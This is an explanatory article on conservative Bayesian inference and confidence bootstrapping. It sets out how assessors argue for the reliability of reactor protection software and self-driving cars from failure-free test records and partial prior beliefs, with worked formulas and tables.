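# Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and confidence bootstrapping: arguing that a system is safe without exhaustive testing

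## Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for judging the reliability of systems whose failure could kill people, such as software that shuts down a nuclear reactor or steers a self-driving car. Much of the work on it comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London. An assessor starts with a modest belief about the system, combines it with a record of failure-free operation, and claims only as much confidence as the least favourable interpretation of that belief allows.

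The method is used to assess how confident we can be that a system that has never failed in tests will not fail in use. If one failure in a hundred uses is tolerable, a few hundred tests without a failure provide much of the evidence needed. But the tolerable rate can be so low that a system much worse than required would still pass every test its makers could practically run.

### What the assessor is trying to measure

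A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a shutdown request, a trip, or a mile driven. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), written $q$, is the unknown chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Each assessment has to define its own bad event, or *mishap*, such as a missed shutdown, any crash, or only a fatal crash.

Software does not wear out, and a program with a bug fails every time the same input meets the same internal state. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attribute the randomness of failures to the inputs, which arrive unpredictably from the outside world and occasionally trigger the bug. How often that happens depends on the *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of demand occurs in real use. A pfd therefore belongs to a system in a particular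 use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of an operating system that is far more reliable at one site than at another. Test demands have to resemble real ones in kind and frequency, or the test measures the wrong $q$.

Most of the calculations also rest on the *independence assumption* that every demand has the same failure probability $q$ and that the outcome of one demand does not influence another. The assumption is seldom exactly true, since a storm, for example, can put a car through several hard situations in a row, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The chance that a system gets through $n$ demands without failing is then $(1-q)^n$.

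### How long a failure-free test has to be

If the system had failed occasionally, the assessor could reasonably estimate $q$ by dividing the number of failures by the number of demands. With no failures, that estimate is zero. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that this is probably too optimistic. Assessors usually look instead for an upper bound, $b$, on $q$ and attach a degree of confidence to it.

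The classical calculation starts by supposing the worst. If $q$ were greater than $b$, the system would pass $n$ demands with a probability below $(1-b)^n$. For 95% confidence, the assessor makes $n$ large enough to bring that probability down to 5%:

$$(1-b)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-b)} \approx \frac{3}{b}$$

The 3 appears because $\ln 0.05$ is nearly −3 and $\ln(1-b)$ is close to $-b$ when $b$ is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

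For $b = 0.001$, or one failure in a thousand demands, the exact answer is 2,995 failure-free demands, or about 3,000. If engineers can simulate one demand a minute, the test takes a little over two days. For one failure in a billion hours, the level aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures, the formula counts hours instead of demands, and the system has to run for about three billion hours without a failure. That would take roughly 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously. The same calculation gives the estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

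*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence, in the classical sense, means that if the failure rate $q$ had been worse than the bound $b$, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been at most 5%. This describes how severe the test was, not a 95% probability that $q$ is below $b$. Stating such a probability requires some view of how likely the various values of $q$ were before the test.

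### Attempts to shorten the test

Two papers published in 1993 argued that even ingenious test methods could not make it feasible to test for the strictest reliability requirements. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system allowed to fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system needs a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take an expected 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected time is still 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets for such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

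Even when engineers repair each bug as they find it, showing very high reliability can take impractically long. *Reliability growth models* estimate the reliability of the repaired program by extrapolating from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to published failure data from six programs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each program's failure rate as bugs were removed, and optimistically assumed that the trend would continue. For the first program, 23 bugs had to be removed before the predicted rate was low enough, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last such bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini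 saw the same pattern in the records of a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

Redundancy does not solve the problem, because practical testing cannot show that redundant versions of a program fail independently. Suppose that separate teams write three versions, each failing once in a million executions, and that the system acts on a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a million million executions, a rate too low for any direct test to demonstrate. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would allow. An input that one team's version handles wrongly is often hard for the other teams too. A long test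 without coincident failures would not establish independence either. In an example that Butler and Finelli constructed, single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times as often as independence would predict, yet a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure.

Their case is weaker for systems that act rarely, because testing time depends on how quickly engineers can run through the demands. Butler and Finelli's figures show that a system receiving one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to reach the target that would take a million years for a flight control system. They excluded such systems as falling outside real-time control. Cheap computing has since extended this exception to more systems. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of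 ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but they questioned whether the simulator is faithful and whether whatever judges each output as right or wrong can be trusted. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a pfd of one in 10,000 or 100,000, beyond which nobody could make a claim. They had proposed no such number. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its makers can collect about it.

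### Adding what was known beforehand

If testing cannot provide enough evidence, the assessor has to draw on other evidence, such as how the developers worked, what they verified, and how similar products have performed. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for combining such knowledge with a test record. The assessor gives each possible state of the system a *prior* probability, multiplies it by the probability of observing the test record if the system is in that state, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The results are the *posterior* probabilities.

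Suppose that a system is either good, with $q = 0.0001$, or bad, with $q = 0.01$, and that the assessor thinks the two equally likely. It then handles 300 demands without failing. A good system does that with probability $0.9999^{300} \approx 0.970$, a bad one with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. So

$$P(\text{good} \mid 300 \text{ successes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.970}{0.5 \times 0.970 + 0.5 \times 0.049} \approx 0.95$$

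On the same test record, an assessor who began 90% sure that the system was good ends more than 99% sure, while one who began 10% sure ends only 69% sure.

What happens when the assessor brings no useful knowledge at all? Littlewood and Strigini worked this out for a system that runs continuously. They gave every failure rate equal weight beforehand and supposed that the system had then run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time $t$ comes out as

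$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives one half, so a failure-free period alone supports only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that it is unrealistic to assume no prior knowledge, since an assessor nearly always knows something, but they did not think that changing how ignorance is represented could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

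They then asked how much prior belief would be needed to meet the requirement after such a short test. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand. Before the test starts, one of the priors they examined that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. A thousand hours without failure raise that to 50%, so the test adds about four percentage points and the rest of the confidence comes from the prior.

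A development method's track record gives only limited support for a belief that strong. If the method has met its target in all $n$ of its past uses, and the assessor has no other information about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, far below the near-certainty that seems necessary for a one-in-a-billion requirement. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that most methods had even that much evidence behind them.

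### The trouble with a complete prior

A real system's pfd could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a textbook Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution over the whole range. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) observes that this means holding beliefs about infinitely many ranges of values. An engineer may have decent grounds for being 80% confident that the pfd is below 0.001, but it is hard to imagine grounds for a precise view of how the remaining 20% is distributed between 0.001 and 1.

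That spread matters a great deal. In the example with 300 demands, suppose the bad system has $q = 0.001$ instead of $q = 0.01$, with the good system and the even odds unchanged. The bad system then survives the test 74% of the time, and the posterior probability that the system is good drops from 95% to 57%. The assessor's prior confidence in the good case and the test record are the same in both versions, and the assessor may have had no reason to choose one value of $q$ for the bad case over the other.

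Assessors commonly pick a standard mathematical curve for the prior, and Bishop and colleagues note that even regulatory documents suggest this. Lorenzo Strigini complains in his slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, that engineers "are asked to pretend they know more than they do". This may do little harm when the record contains many failures, because the data then far outweigh the prior. Zhao and colleagues stress that with few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the curve.

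The uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values of $q$, shows how this happens. It commits the assessor to even odds that the system fails on more than half of its demands, which no one believes of a reactor protection system, even though the prior looks neutral. It also gives nearly the same result as the classical calculation. When Zhao and colleagues computed the fatality-free miles that a self-driving car would need, the two answers differed by exactly one mile. Anyone who reads the classical 95% as a probability about the system is in effect using a uniform prior.

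Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the required amount of testing depends on the shape of the prior distribution. Their target was a probability of about 99% that the next 46 demands would pass without failure. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands suffice. They then kept only three facts about that prior: how much probability it places on failure probabilities below one in a million, above a second boundary, and between the two. Among all the distributions that agree with those facts, they used the one that gives the lowest probability of passing the next 46 demands. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on the second boundary. This roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from the smooth shape of the uniform prior,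 for which nobody had offered an argument. The larger figures are still a poor guide to how long a real test should be, because no sensible assessor would start from beliefs this weak.

### Keeping only the beliefs that can be defended

In CBI, the assessor writes down a *partial prior*, a few probability statements that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the developers met their target. Many complete distributions fit those statements. CBI finds the *worst-case prior*, the distribution among them that gives the least favourable answer after accounting for the operating record, and the assessor reports that answer. The worst-case prior usually puts its probability on a few isolated values, and Salako and Muhammad note that it does not represent what the assessor believes. It also depends on the question, so a distribution that is pessimistic about the next thousand demands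 may be optimistic about a bound on $q$. CBI adds no evidence, so when the requirement is extreme, the answer still depends heavily on the few stated beliefs, which someone has to justify.

Even if we cannot show that a system's failure rate is tiny over its whole life, we may be able to show that it will probably get through the next year without a mishap. That is often enough to decide whether to run it for that year. Confidence bootstrapping builds on this by extending operation in steps, using safe operation on a small scale to justify the next, larger step. Bishop and colleagues use "bootstrapping" in its everyday sense, and the method is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name, which resamples data.

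## A nuclear protection system that may contain no faults

A reactor protection system monitors a nuclear plant's instruments and shuts the reactor down when the readings become dangerous. It rarely has to act. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that faces 100 demands in its lifetime, and engineers can simulate many times that number before the plant opens. The system's job may also be simple enough for the developers to write software with no faults, in which case its pfd is exactly zero. The probability that they have done so is the *probability of fault-freeness*, $P_0$. A "fault" here means one that would make the system break a safety requirement in its intended use, so a misspelt message on an operator's screen does not count.

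### What the UK regulator asks for

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, expects two separate arguments, or "legs", for a safety system that depends on software. *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) describes them for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) equipment. One leg is *production excellence*, which means showing that the developers did good work at every stage from first specification to commissioned system. According to a paper by Guerra, published by the consultancy Adelard, this includes design practice that follows current software standards, a modern quality management system, and tests that check every function.

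The other leg is *independent confidence-building measures*, in which people who did not build the system assess it with methods that differ from the builders'. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that these measures include statistical testing, in which assessors run the software on a large random sample of realistic demands. The current edition of the regulator's guide, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), is technically unchanged from the previous one.

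CBI needs one input from each leg. Production excellence gives the assessor grounds for a prior belief, and statistical testing provides the failure-free record.

The regulator's principles draw partly on experience with Sizewell B, a reactor licensed in the UK in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount the licensing in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The software in the main protection system was supposed to have a pfd no worse than one in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware shutdown system, for which the designers could make a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on qualitative evidence, including the quality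 of the production process and extensive analysis of the code. Engineers did not run the statistical tests that supported one in 1,000 with high confidence until after the reactor was licensed.

Nobody had said how confident the regulator needed to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 as certain. A later research report for ONR still recommended guidance on how confidence-building measures can support the software failure figures used in models of plant risk.

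### Claiming less than one believes

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues asked whether the Sizewell reasoning can be made sound. A plant's risk model needs the probability that the protection system fails on its next demand. Since nobody knows the system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd), $q$, this probability is the *expected pfd*, the average of the values of $q$ the assessor thinks possible, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks each one is.

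Suppose an assessor has confidence $a$ that the pfd is no higher than some target $\varepsilon$, and will not commit to anything more. The worst distribution that fits this belief puts probability $a$ on $\varepsilon$ itself, the highest value that still meets the target. The remaining $1-a$ goes to $q = 1$, a system that fails every time. The expected pfd is then

$$a\varepsilon + (1-a)$$

With 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0001, the expected pfd comes to 0.0101. Almost all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, so a stricter target would hardly help. To bring the expected pfd down to 0.001, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the target of 0.0001. Prior belief alone therefore can't support the Sizewell argument unless the experts are almost certain.

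A short test changes this greatly, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. The table gives the worst-case expected pfd for an assessor who is 99% confident before testing that the pfd is at most 0.0005. The columns differ only in how much of that 99% the assessor assigns to the system having no faults.

| Failure-free demands | No stated belief in fault-freeness | $P_0$ = 50% | $P_0$ = 90% |
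|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

After 50 demands, the worst place for the remaining 1% moves from $q = 1$ to about $q = 0.02$, where a system would pass such a test 36% of the time. In the column with no stated belief that the system is fault-free, the figure can never drop below 0.0005, because the worst-case prior keeps the whole 99% at that value however long the test runs. A belief that $q$ may be exactly zero removes this floor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues also think experts can hold this belief more comfortably. It is much easier to argue that a program is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that it may have no faults than to argue that it is too complex to be correct but fails less than once in a million demands.

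The plant's owner cannot tell directly from an expected pfd how likely the system is to get through its working life. With 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0001 and no test, the worst-case probability of surviving 100 demands is 98%. This allows for a 1% chance that the system fails on every demand, and otherwise it survives all 100 with a probability of at least 99%. The expected pfd in this worst case is 0.0101, and if each demand failed independently with that probability, the system would have only a 36% chance of surviving 100 demands. An assessor who wants to know about survival therefore has to calculate the worst-case probability of survival directly instead of deriving it from the expected pfd.

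### Deriving the guarantee from fault-freeness

Strigini and Povyakalo did this for an assessor who states only $P_0$. The system has passed $n$ demands without failing, and the assessor wants to know how likely it is to pass the next $m$.

Put probability $P_0$ on $q = 0$ and, for the moment, all the rest on a single unknown value of $q$. A fault-free system is certain to pass the test, while a faulty one passes with probability $(1-q)^n$. The probability of passing the test and then the next $m$ demands has the same form, with $n+m$ in place of $n$. Dividing this by the probability of passing the test alone gives the posterior confidence:

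$$C = \frac{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{n}}$$

Now write $x$ for $(1-q)^n$, the chance that the faulty system passes the test, and $k$ for $m/n$, the *extension factor*, which compares the future demands with the past ones. Since $(1-q)^{n+m} = x^{1+k}$, the lowest confidence is

$$C_{\min} = \min_{0<x<1} \frac{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,x^{1+k}}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,x}$$

The result depends on $n$ and $m$ only through their ratio, so a thousand failure-free demands support the same confidence in the next 5,000 as a million do in the next five million.

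To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero, which gives

$$(1+k)P_0x^k + k(1-P_0)x^{1+k} = P_0$$

For $P_0 = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the equation becomes $5.4x^5 + 0.5x^6 = 0.9$, and its solution is close to $x = 0.69$. Then

$$C_{\min} \approx \frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.69^6}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.69} \approx \frac{0.911}{0.969} \approx 0.94$$

So an assessor who was 90% sure that the system had no faults before seeing it pass 1,000 demands can now be at least 94% sure that it will pass the next 5,000.

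The worst value of $q$ is neither tiny nor large, as the next table shows for this example.

| Failure probability $q$ of the faulty system | Chance it passed the 1,000 past demands | Chance it passes the next 5,000 | Overall confidence in the next 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 61% | 96.4% |
| 0.00037 | 69% | 16% | 94.0% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.7% | 96.1% |
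| 0.01 | 0.004% | practically 0% | over 99.99% |

A faulty system that fails once in 100,000 demands would probably pass the test, but it would probably also get through the next 5,000 demands without failing. One that fails once in a hundred would almost certainly have failed the test, so a clean record practically rules it out. The greatest danger is a system that fails about once in 2,700 demands, because it has a good chance of passing the test and then failing soon afterwards.

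Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the answer would be no lower if the assessor spread the remaining belief over several values of $q$. Suppose half of the faulty 10% lies at a $q$ that gives a 90% chance of passing the test, and the other half at a $q$ that gives a 50% chance. The average chance of passing is 70%, so a single $q$ that gives a 70% chance would make the test record equally probable. But the chance of passing both the test and the five-times-longer future period is $0.7^6$, or 12%, for the single value, against 27% for the mixture, the average of $0.9^6$ and $0.5^6$. The mixture's chance is higher because a faulty system that passes the test is more likely to come from the half with the 90% chance. Overall confidence is 95.6% with the mixture and 94.0% with the single value. The same replacement works for any spread of belief, so the worst-case prior always has one point at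 zero and one other point.

For a protection system with $P_0 = 0.9$, a test of 1,000 demands and a lifetime of 100 demands, the formula gives 99.6% confidence that the system will never fail when needed. Even $P_0 = 0.5$ gives 97.4%. Strigini and Povyakalo mention the test plans for the protection system of the European Pressurised Reactor as a case where the tests might far outnumber the real demands. When the future is much longer than the test, the guaranteed confidence falls towards $P_0$, but never below it, because a fault-free system survives for any length of time.

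The formula also shows how much optimism a smooth prior can add unnoticed. Suppose the assessor keeps $P_0 = 0.9$ but spreads the other 10% evenly over all values of $q$ between 0 and 1. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that this makes the conclusion much more optimistic, although it looks harsh to assume that a faulty system fails on half of its demands on average. Nearly all systems that bad would fail the test right away. In the example with 1,000 past and 5,000 future demands, the chance of a failure drops from 6% to about 0.01%.

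### Where a belief in fault-freeness could come from

Most of the guarantee for a long future depends on $P_0$, so somebody has to justify its value. Strigini and Povyakalo are doubtful about asking experts to estimate it. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software assessor sees few products and rarely learns their true pfd.

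They suggest two arguments based on past records instead. An organisation may have used the same process to build a series of similar products, none of which has shown a fault. Or its verification methods may have a record of catching nearly all faults. Combined with an estimate of how many faults there were to catch, that record gives a probability that none remain. Neither argument can be conclusive. The new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and even the old ones may contain faults that years of use and scrutiny have not revealed.

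The remedy is to claim slightly less, namely that the pfd is probably no worse than a very small value $q_S$. The assessor then moves the point at $q = 0$ to $q_S$. If $q_S$ times the number of future demands, $m$, is far below one, the answer hardly changes, but the guarantee can never exceed $(1-q_S)^m$. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn that an assessor who starts with $q_S = 0.001$ would still treat the pfd as 0.001 after a billion failure-free demands. To claim more, the assessor needs other evidence that justifies a smaller $q_S$.

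A belief that a program has no faults is easier to reuse than a belief about its pfd. The pfd changes with the operational profile, but a fault-free program handles every demand correctly however often each kind arises. The same $P_0$ can therefore be used for the product at another plant, as long as the range of demands and the required responses are the same.

Strigini and Povyakalo admit that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and they expect the approach to suit organisations that keep good internal records. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to validate the whole approach, from confidence in fault-freeness based on software standards to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. Until someone collects such data, a $P_0$ of 90% for a particular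 protection system is a judgement.

### Stating more than one belief

An assessor can often state more than a single $P_0$. In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad published a general solution for this case. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and states how likely $q$ is to lie in each. Many distributions fit these statements, but for each one there is another that puts all of an interval's probability on a single point and gives the same posterior confidence. The problem is then to choose those points.

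When the record contains no failures, there is one most damaging value of $q$, which they call $y_*$. Each interval's probability goes as close to $y_*$ as the interval allows. Intervals below $y_*$ put theirs at the upper end, intervals above it at the lower end, and the interval that contains $y_*$ puts its probability on $y_*$ itself. The damaging value and the guaranteed confidence $C$ satisfy

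$$C = (1+k)(1-y_*)^m$$

The values of $C$ and $y_*$ depend on each other, so the assessor finds them by *fixed-point iteration*. The assessor guesses a value for $C$, works out $y_*$ from it, places the probabilities, calculates the resulting confidence, and uses that as the next guess. In the example with $P_0 = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, starting from a guess of 1, the first round gives 0.93996 and the second 0.93993, after which the value barely changes. Salako and Muhammad found that the iteration converged quickly in every case of this kind that they checked, though they have not proved that it works for CBI problems in general. They proved that Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case with one point at zero and one interval above it.

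The theorem also explains why, in their comparison, CBI needed about ten times as many failure-free demands as a uniform prior to give 99% confidence that the next 46 would also be failure-free. With the boundaries between the three intervals at 0.000001 and 0.0001, CBI needed 46,861 demands and the uniform prior needed 4,602. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues also give 4,602 as the test length for 99% confidence in a pfd below one in 1,000, the figure that mattered at Sizewell.

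Solving the equations for this case gives a $y_*$ of about 0.00024. The uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability evenly over pfds from 0.0001 to 1, so a few hundred demands without a failure eliminate most of it. The worst-case prior puts the same 99.99% at 0.00024, or about one failure in 4,200 demands. It takes many thousands of demands without a failure to provide strong evidence against a pfd of 0.00024.

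With the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are also enough for about 90% confidence that the next 500 demands will be failure-free, or 82% for the next 1,000. CBI requires 49,322 and 51,882 failure-free demands for the same two claims. It uses a different worst-case prior for each claim, because the pfd that most reduces confidence depends on how many future demands the claim covers.

### What one failure does

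Suppose the protection system passes 99,999 test demands and fails one. If the assessor has stated only $P_0$, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero.

A fault-free system cannot fail, so the failure eliminates the point at $q = 0$ and everything that $P_0$ contributed. The system must be faulty, and the assessor has said nothing about how likely a faulty system is to fail. The worst-case prior can therefore put all of its remaining probability at a value of $q$ arbitrarily close to 1. Such a system would have been extremely unlikely to pass 99,999 demands, but Bayes' theorem compares only the possibilities that the prior includes, and the failure has ruled out the only alternative. The guaranteed confidence for the next $m$ demands is $(1-q)^m$, which goes to zero as $q$ approaches 1.

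To prevent this, the assessor needs a reason to believe that the system is very good even if it is imperfect. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who has not stated a $P_0$ needs at least three intervals. The middle one has to start above zero, so that a system in it could plausibly have failed once, and end well below 1. An assessor who states a separate $P_0$ also needs three intervals above zero, because the lowest reaches down to zero and the worst-case prior can place its probability at values so close to zero that the observed failure eliminates it too.

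Suppose the assessor gives some probability to a pfd between one in a million and one in 100,000, in addition to $P_0$ and the probability of a pfd below one in a million. After a failure, further successful demands raise the guarantee for the next 10,000 demands towards $(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}$, or 90.5%. If this range extends up to one in 1,000 instead, the guarantee cannot exceed 0.0045%, however many successes follow. The upper end of the range therefore matters as much as the probability assigned to it.

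In the comparison with the uniform prior, the three intervals meet this condition. With one failure in the record, the claim about the next 46 demands requires 9,229 demands in total under the uniform prior and 52,320 under CBI. The failure adds about 5,500 demands to the CBI requirement, but the guarantee still holds.

Strigini and Povyakalo do not regard the collapse to zero as a weakness. When a product fails after everyone thought it practically free of design faults, its owner normally takes it out of service and looks for the cause. The owner may then repair the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior, or show that the failure had another cause or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable. In each case, the old argument no longer applies. This reasoning fits a reactor protection system, where a single missed shutdown during testing would stop licensing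 anyway. It is less convincing for a system that is good enough but bound to fail sometimes.

Restarting the test after a repair can also be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Bev Littlewood and David Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair made no difference.

### Is the method too pessimistic?

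CBI can give a guarantee of zero for a system that has passed 99,999 demands out of 100,000. This means that the assessor has given no reason to exclude a terrible system, not that the system will fail. Salako and Muhammad argue that CBI can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. Anyone who finds the guarantee absurd must have a reason to exclude a terrible system, and can add that reason to the prior.

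To support the claim about 46 future demands, CBI needs 46,861 failure-free demands when it starts from the three weak beliefs taken from the uniform prior. With $P_0 = 0.9$ as the only prior belief, Strigini and Povyakalo's formula needs only about 160. The method is equally cautious in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand. CBI is therefore not inherently pessimistic, but a generous $P_0$ can make nearly any test look sufficient.

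The reply does not solve the practical problem. If the assessor stated only $P_0$, a system that failed once in 100,000 demands and one that failed on every other demand both get a guarantee of zero, which doesn't help a regulator choose between them. Strigini and Povyakalo themselves call pessimism a two-edged sword, because it avoids dangerous errors but can make a prediction useless.

A related approach, *robust Bayesian analysis*, finds both the lowest and the highest posterior probability among all the priors that fit the assessor's beliefs, and uses the gap to judge how much the choice of prior matters. In the example with $P_0 = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, confidence could be anywhere from 94% to practically 100%. A robust analyst would ask whether this gap of six percentage points is small enough to ignore, while a conservative assessor needs to know only whether 94% is acceptable.

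A prior that is conservative for one claim can be optimistic for another. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the worst-case prior for survival to calculate any other figure. In the same example, that prior gives a 93% posterior probability that the system is fault-free, but only 90% is guaranteed, because the faulty 10% could lie at a pfd so close to zero that the test provides no evidence against it. Two years earlier, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues had calculated a probability of fault-freeness from the prior that is worst for the expected pfd. For an assessor with $P_0 = 0.5$ and 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005, they obtained a "conservative" 62% after 1,000 failure-free demands. Another prior that fits the same beliefs, with the faulty 49% at a pfd just above zero, leaves the probability at about 50%.

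## A self-driving car that must match human drivers

Engineers can test a reactor protection system on many more demands than it will ever meet, but they can't do this with a self-driving car, because each mile is a demand and a large fleet drives millions of miles a week. Deaths are so rare that even a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would probably drive a million miles without one. The car also shares the road with other drivers, who will cause some crashes whatever it does.

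### How far a test fleet would have to drive

The best-known estimate of the miles required comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

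If deaths occur, the test gets longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that a car was safe enough, and that developers would need other kinds of evidence.

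*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car-industry studies used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the exact probability of a run without failures. They used the bell curve for tests in which deaths occur, and recommended it only when the expected number of deaths is above 30.

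### What prior confidence adds

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, asked how much shorter the test could be if the assessor already had reason to think the car was safe. Here $q$ is the probability of a fatality per mile. The developers aim for an engineering target $\varepsilon$, and the assessor has prior confidence $a$ that they have met it. The assessor must show that $q$ is no higher than a weaker bound $b$, here the human rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$.

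When the record contains no deaths, the worst-case prior has two points. It puts probability $a$ on $\varepsilon$ itself, because a car with that rate is the likeliest of the good cars to have had a death by now, so a clean record supports it least. The remaining $1-a$ goes just above $b$, where a car narrowly fails to match human drivers and has the best chance of any bad car of a clean record. Nothing goes between $\varepsilon$ and $b$, since a car there would satisfy the claim. After $n$ miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence that $q$ is at most $b$ is

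$$C = \frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

Solving for $n$, and using the fact that both rates are tiny, gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{b-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{C(1-a)}{(1-C)\,a}$$

Suppose the developers aimed for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. For $C = 0.95$, the logarithm is $\ln(19 \times 0.1/0.9)$, or about 0.747, and the difference $b-\varepsilon$ is $1.079 \times 10^{-8}$. Dividing the logarithm by the difference gives about 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

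The saving depends heavily on $a$:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives the car even odds of meeting the target needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, and a more doubtful assessor needs more. The last row follows because someone who is already 95% sure that the car meets the target must be at least 95% sure of the weaker claim.

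The 69 million miles are a weak test of the car. A car whose fatality rate is just above the human rate would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death. A record of no deaths would therefore only roughly halve the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%, and the rest of the assessor's confidence comes from the prior.

The mileage required depends on how far the target $\varepsilon$ is below $b$. With $a$ still at 90%, a target of one tenth of the human rate requires 76 million miles, hardly more than a target of one hundredth. A target of half the human rate requires 137 million, and a target of nine tenths requires about 686 million, well beyond the RAND figure. If $\varepsilon$ equals $b$, the two powers in the formula cancel, leaving $C = a$ however far the car drives. The worst-case prior then describes cars on either side of the bound with practically the same rate, and no test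 can tell them apart. Prior confidence therefore shortens the test only if it is confidence in a rate clearly lower than the one being claimed. For the same reason, no amount of driving without a death can support a bound below $\varepsilon$.

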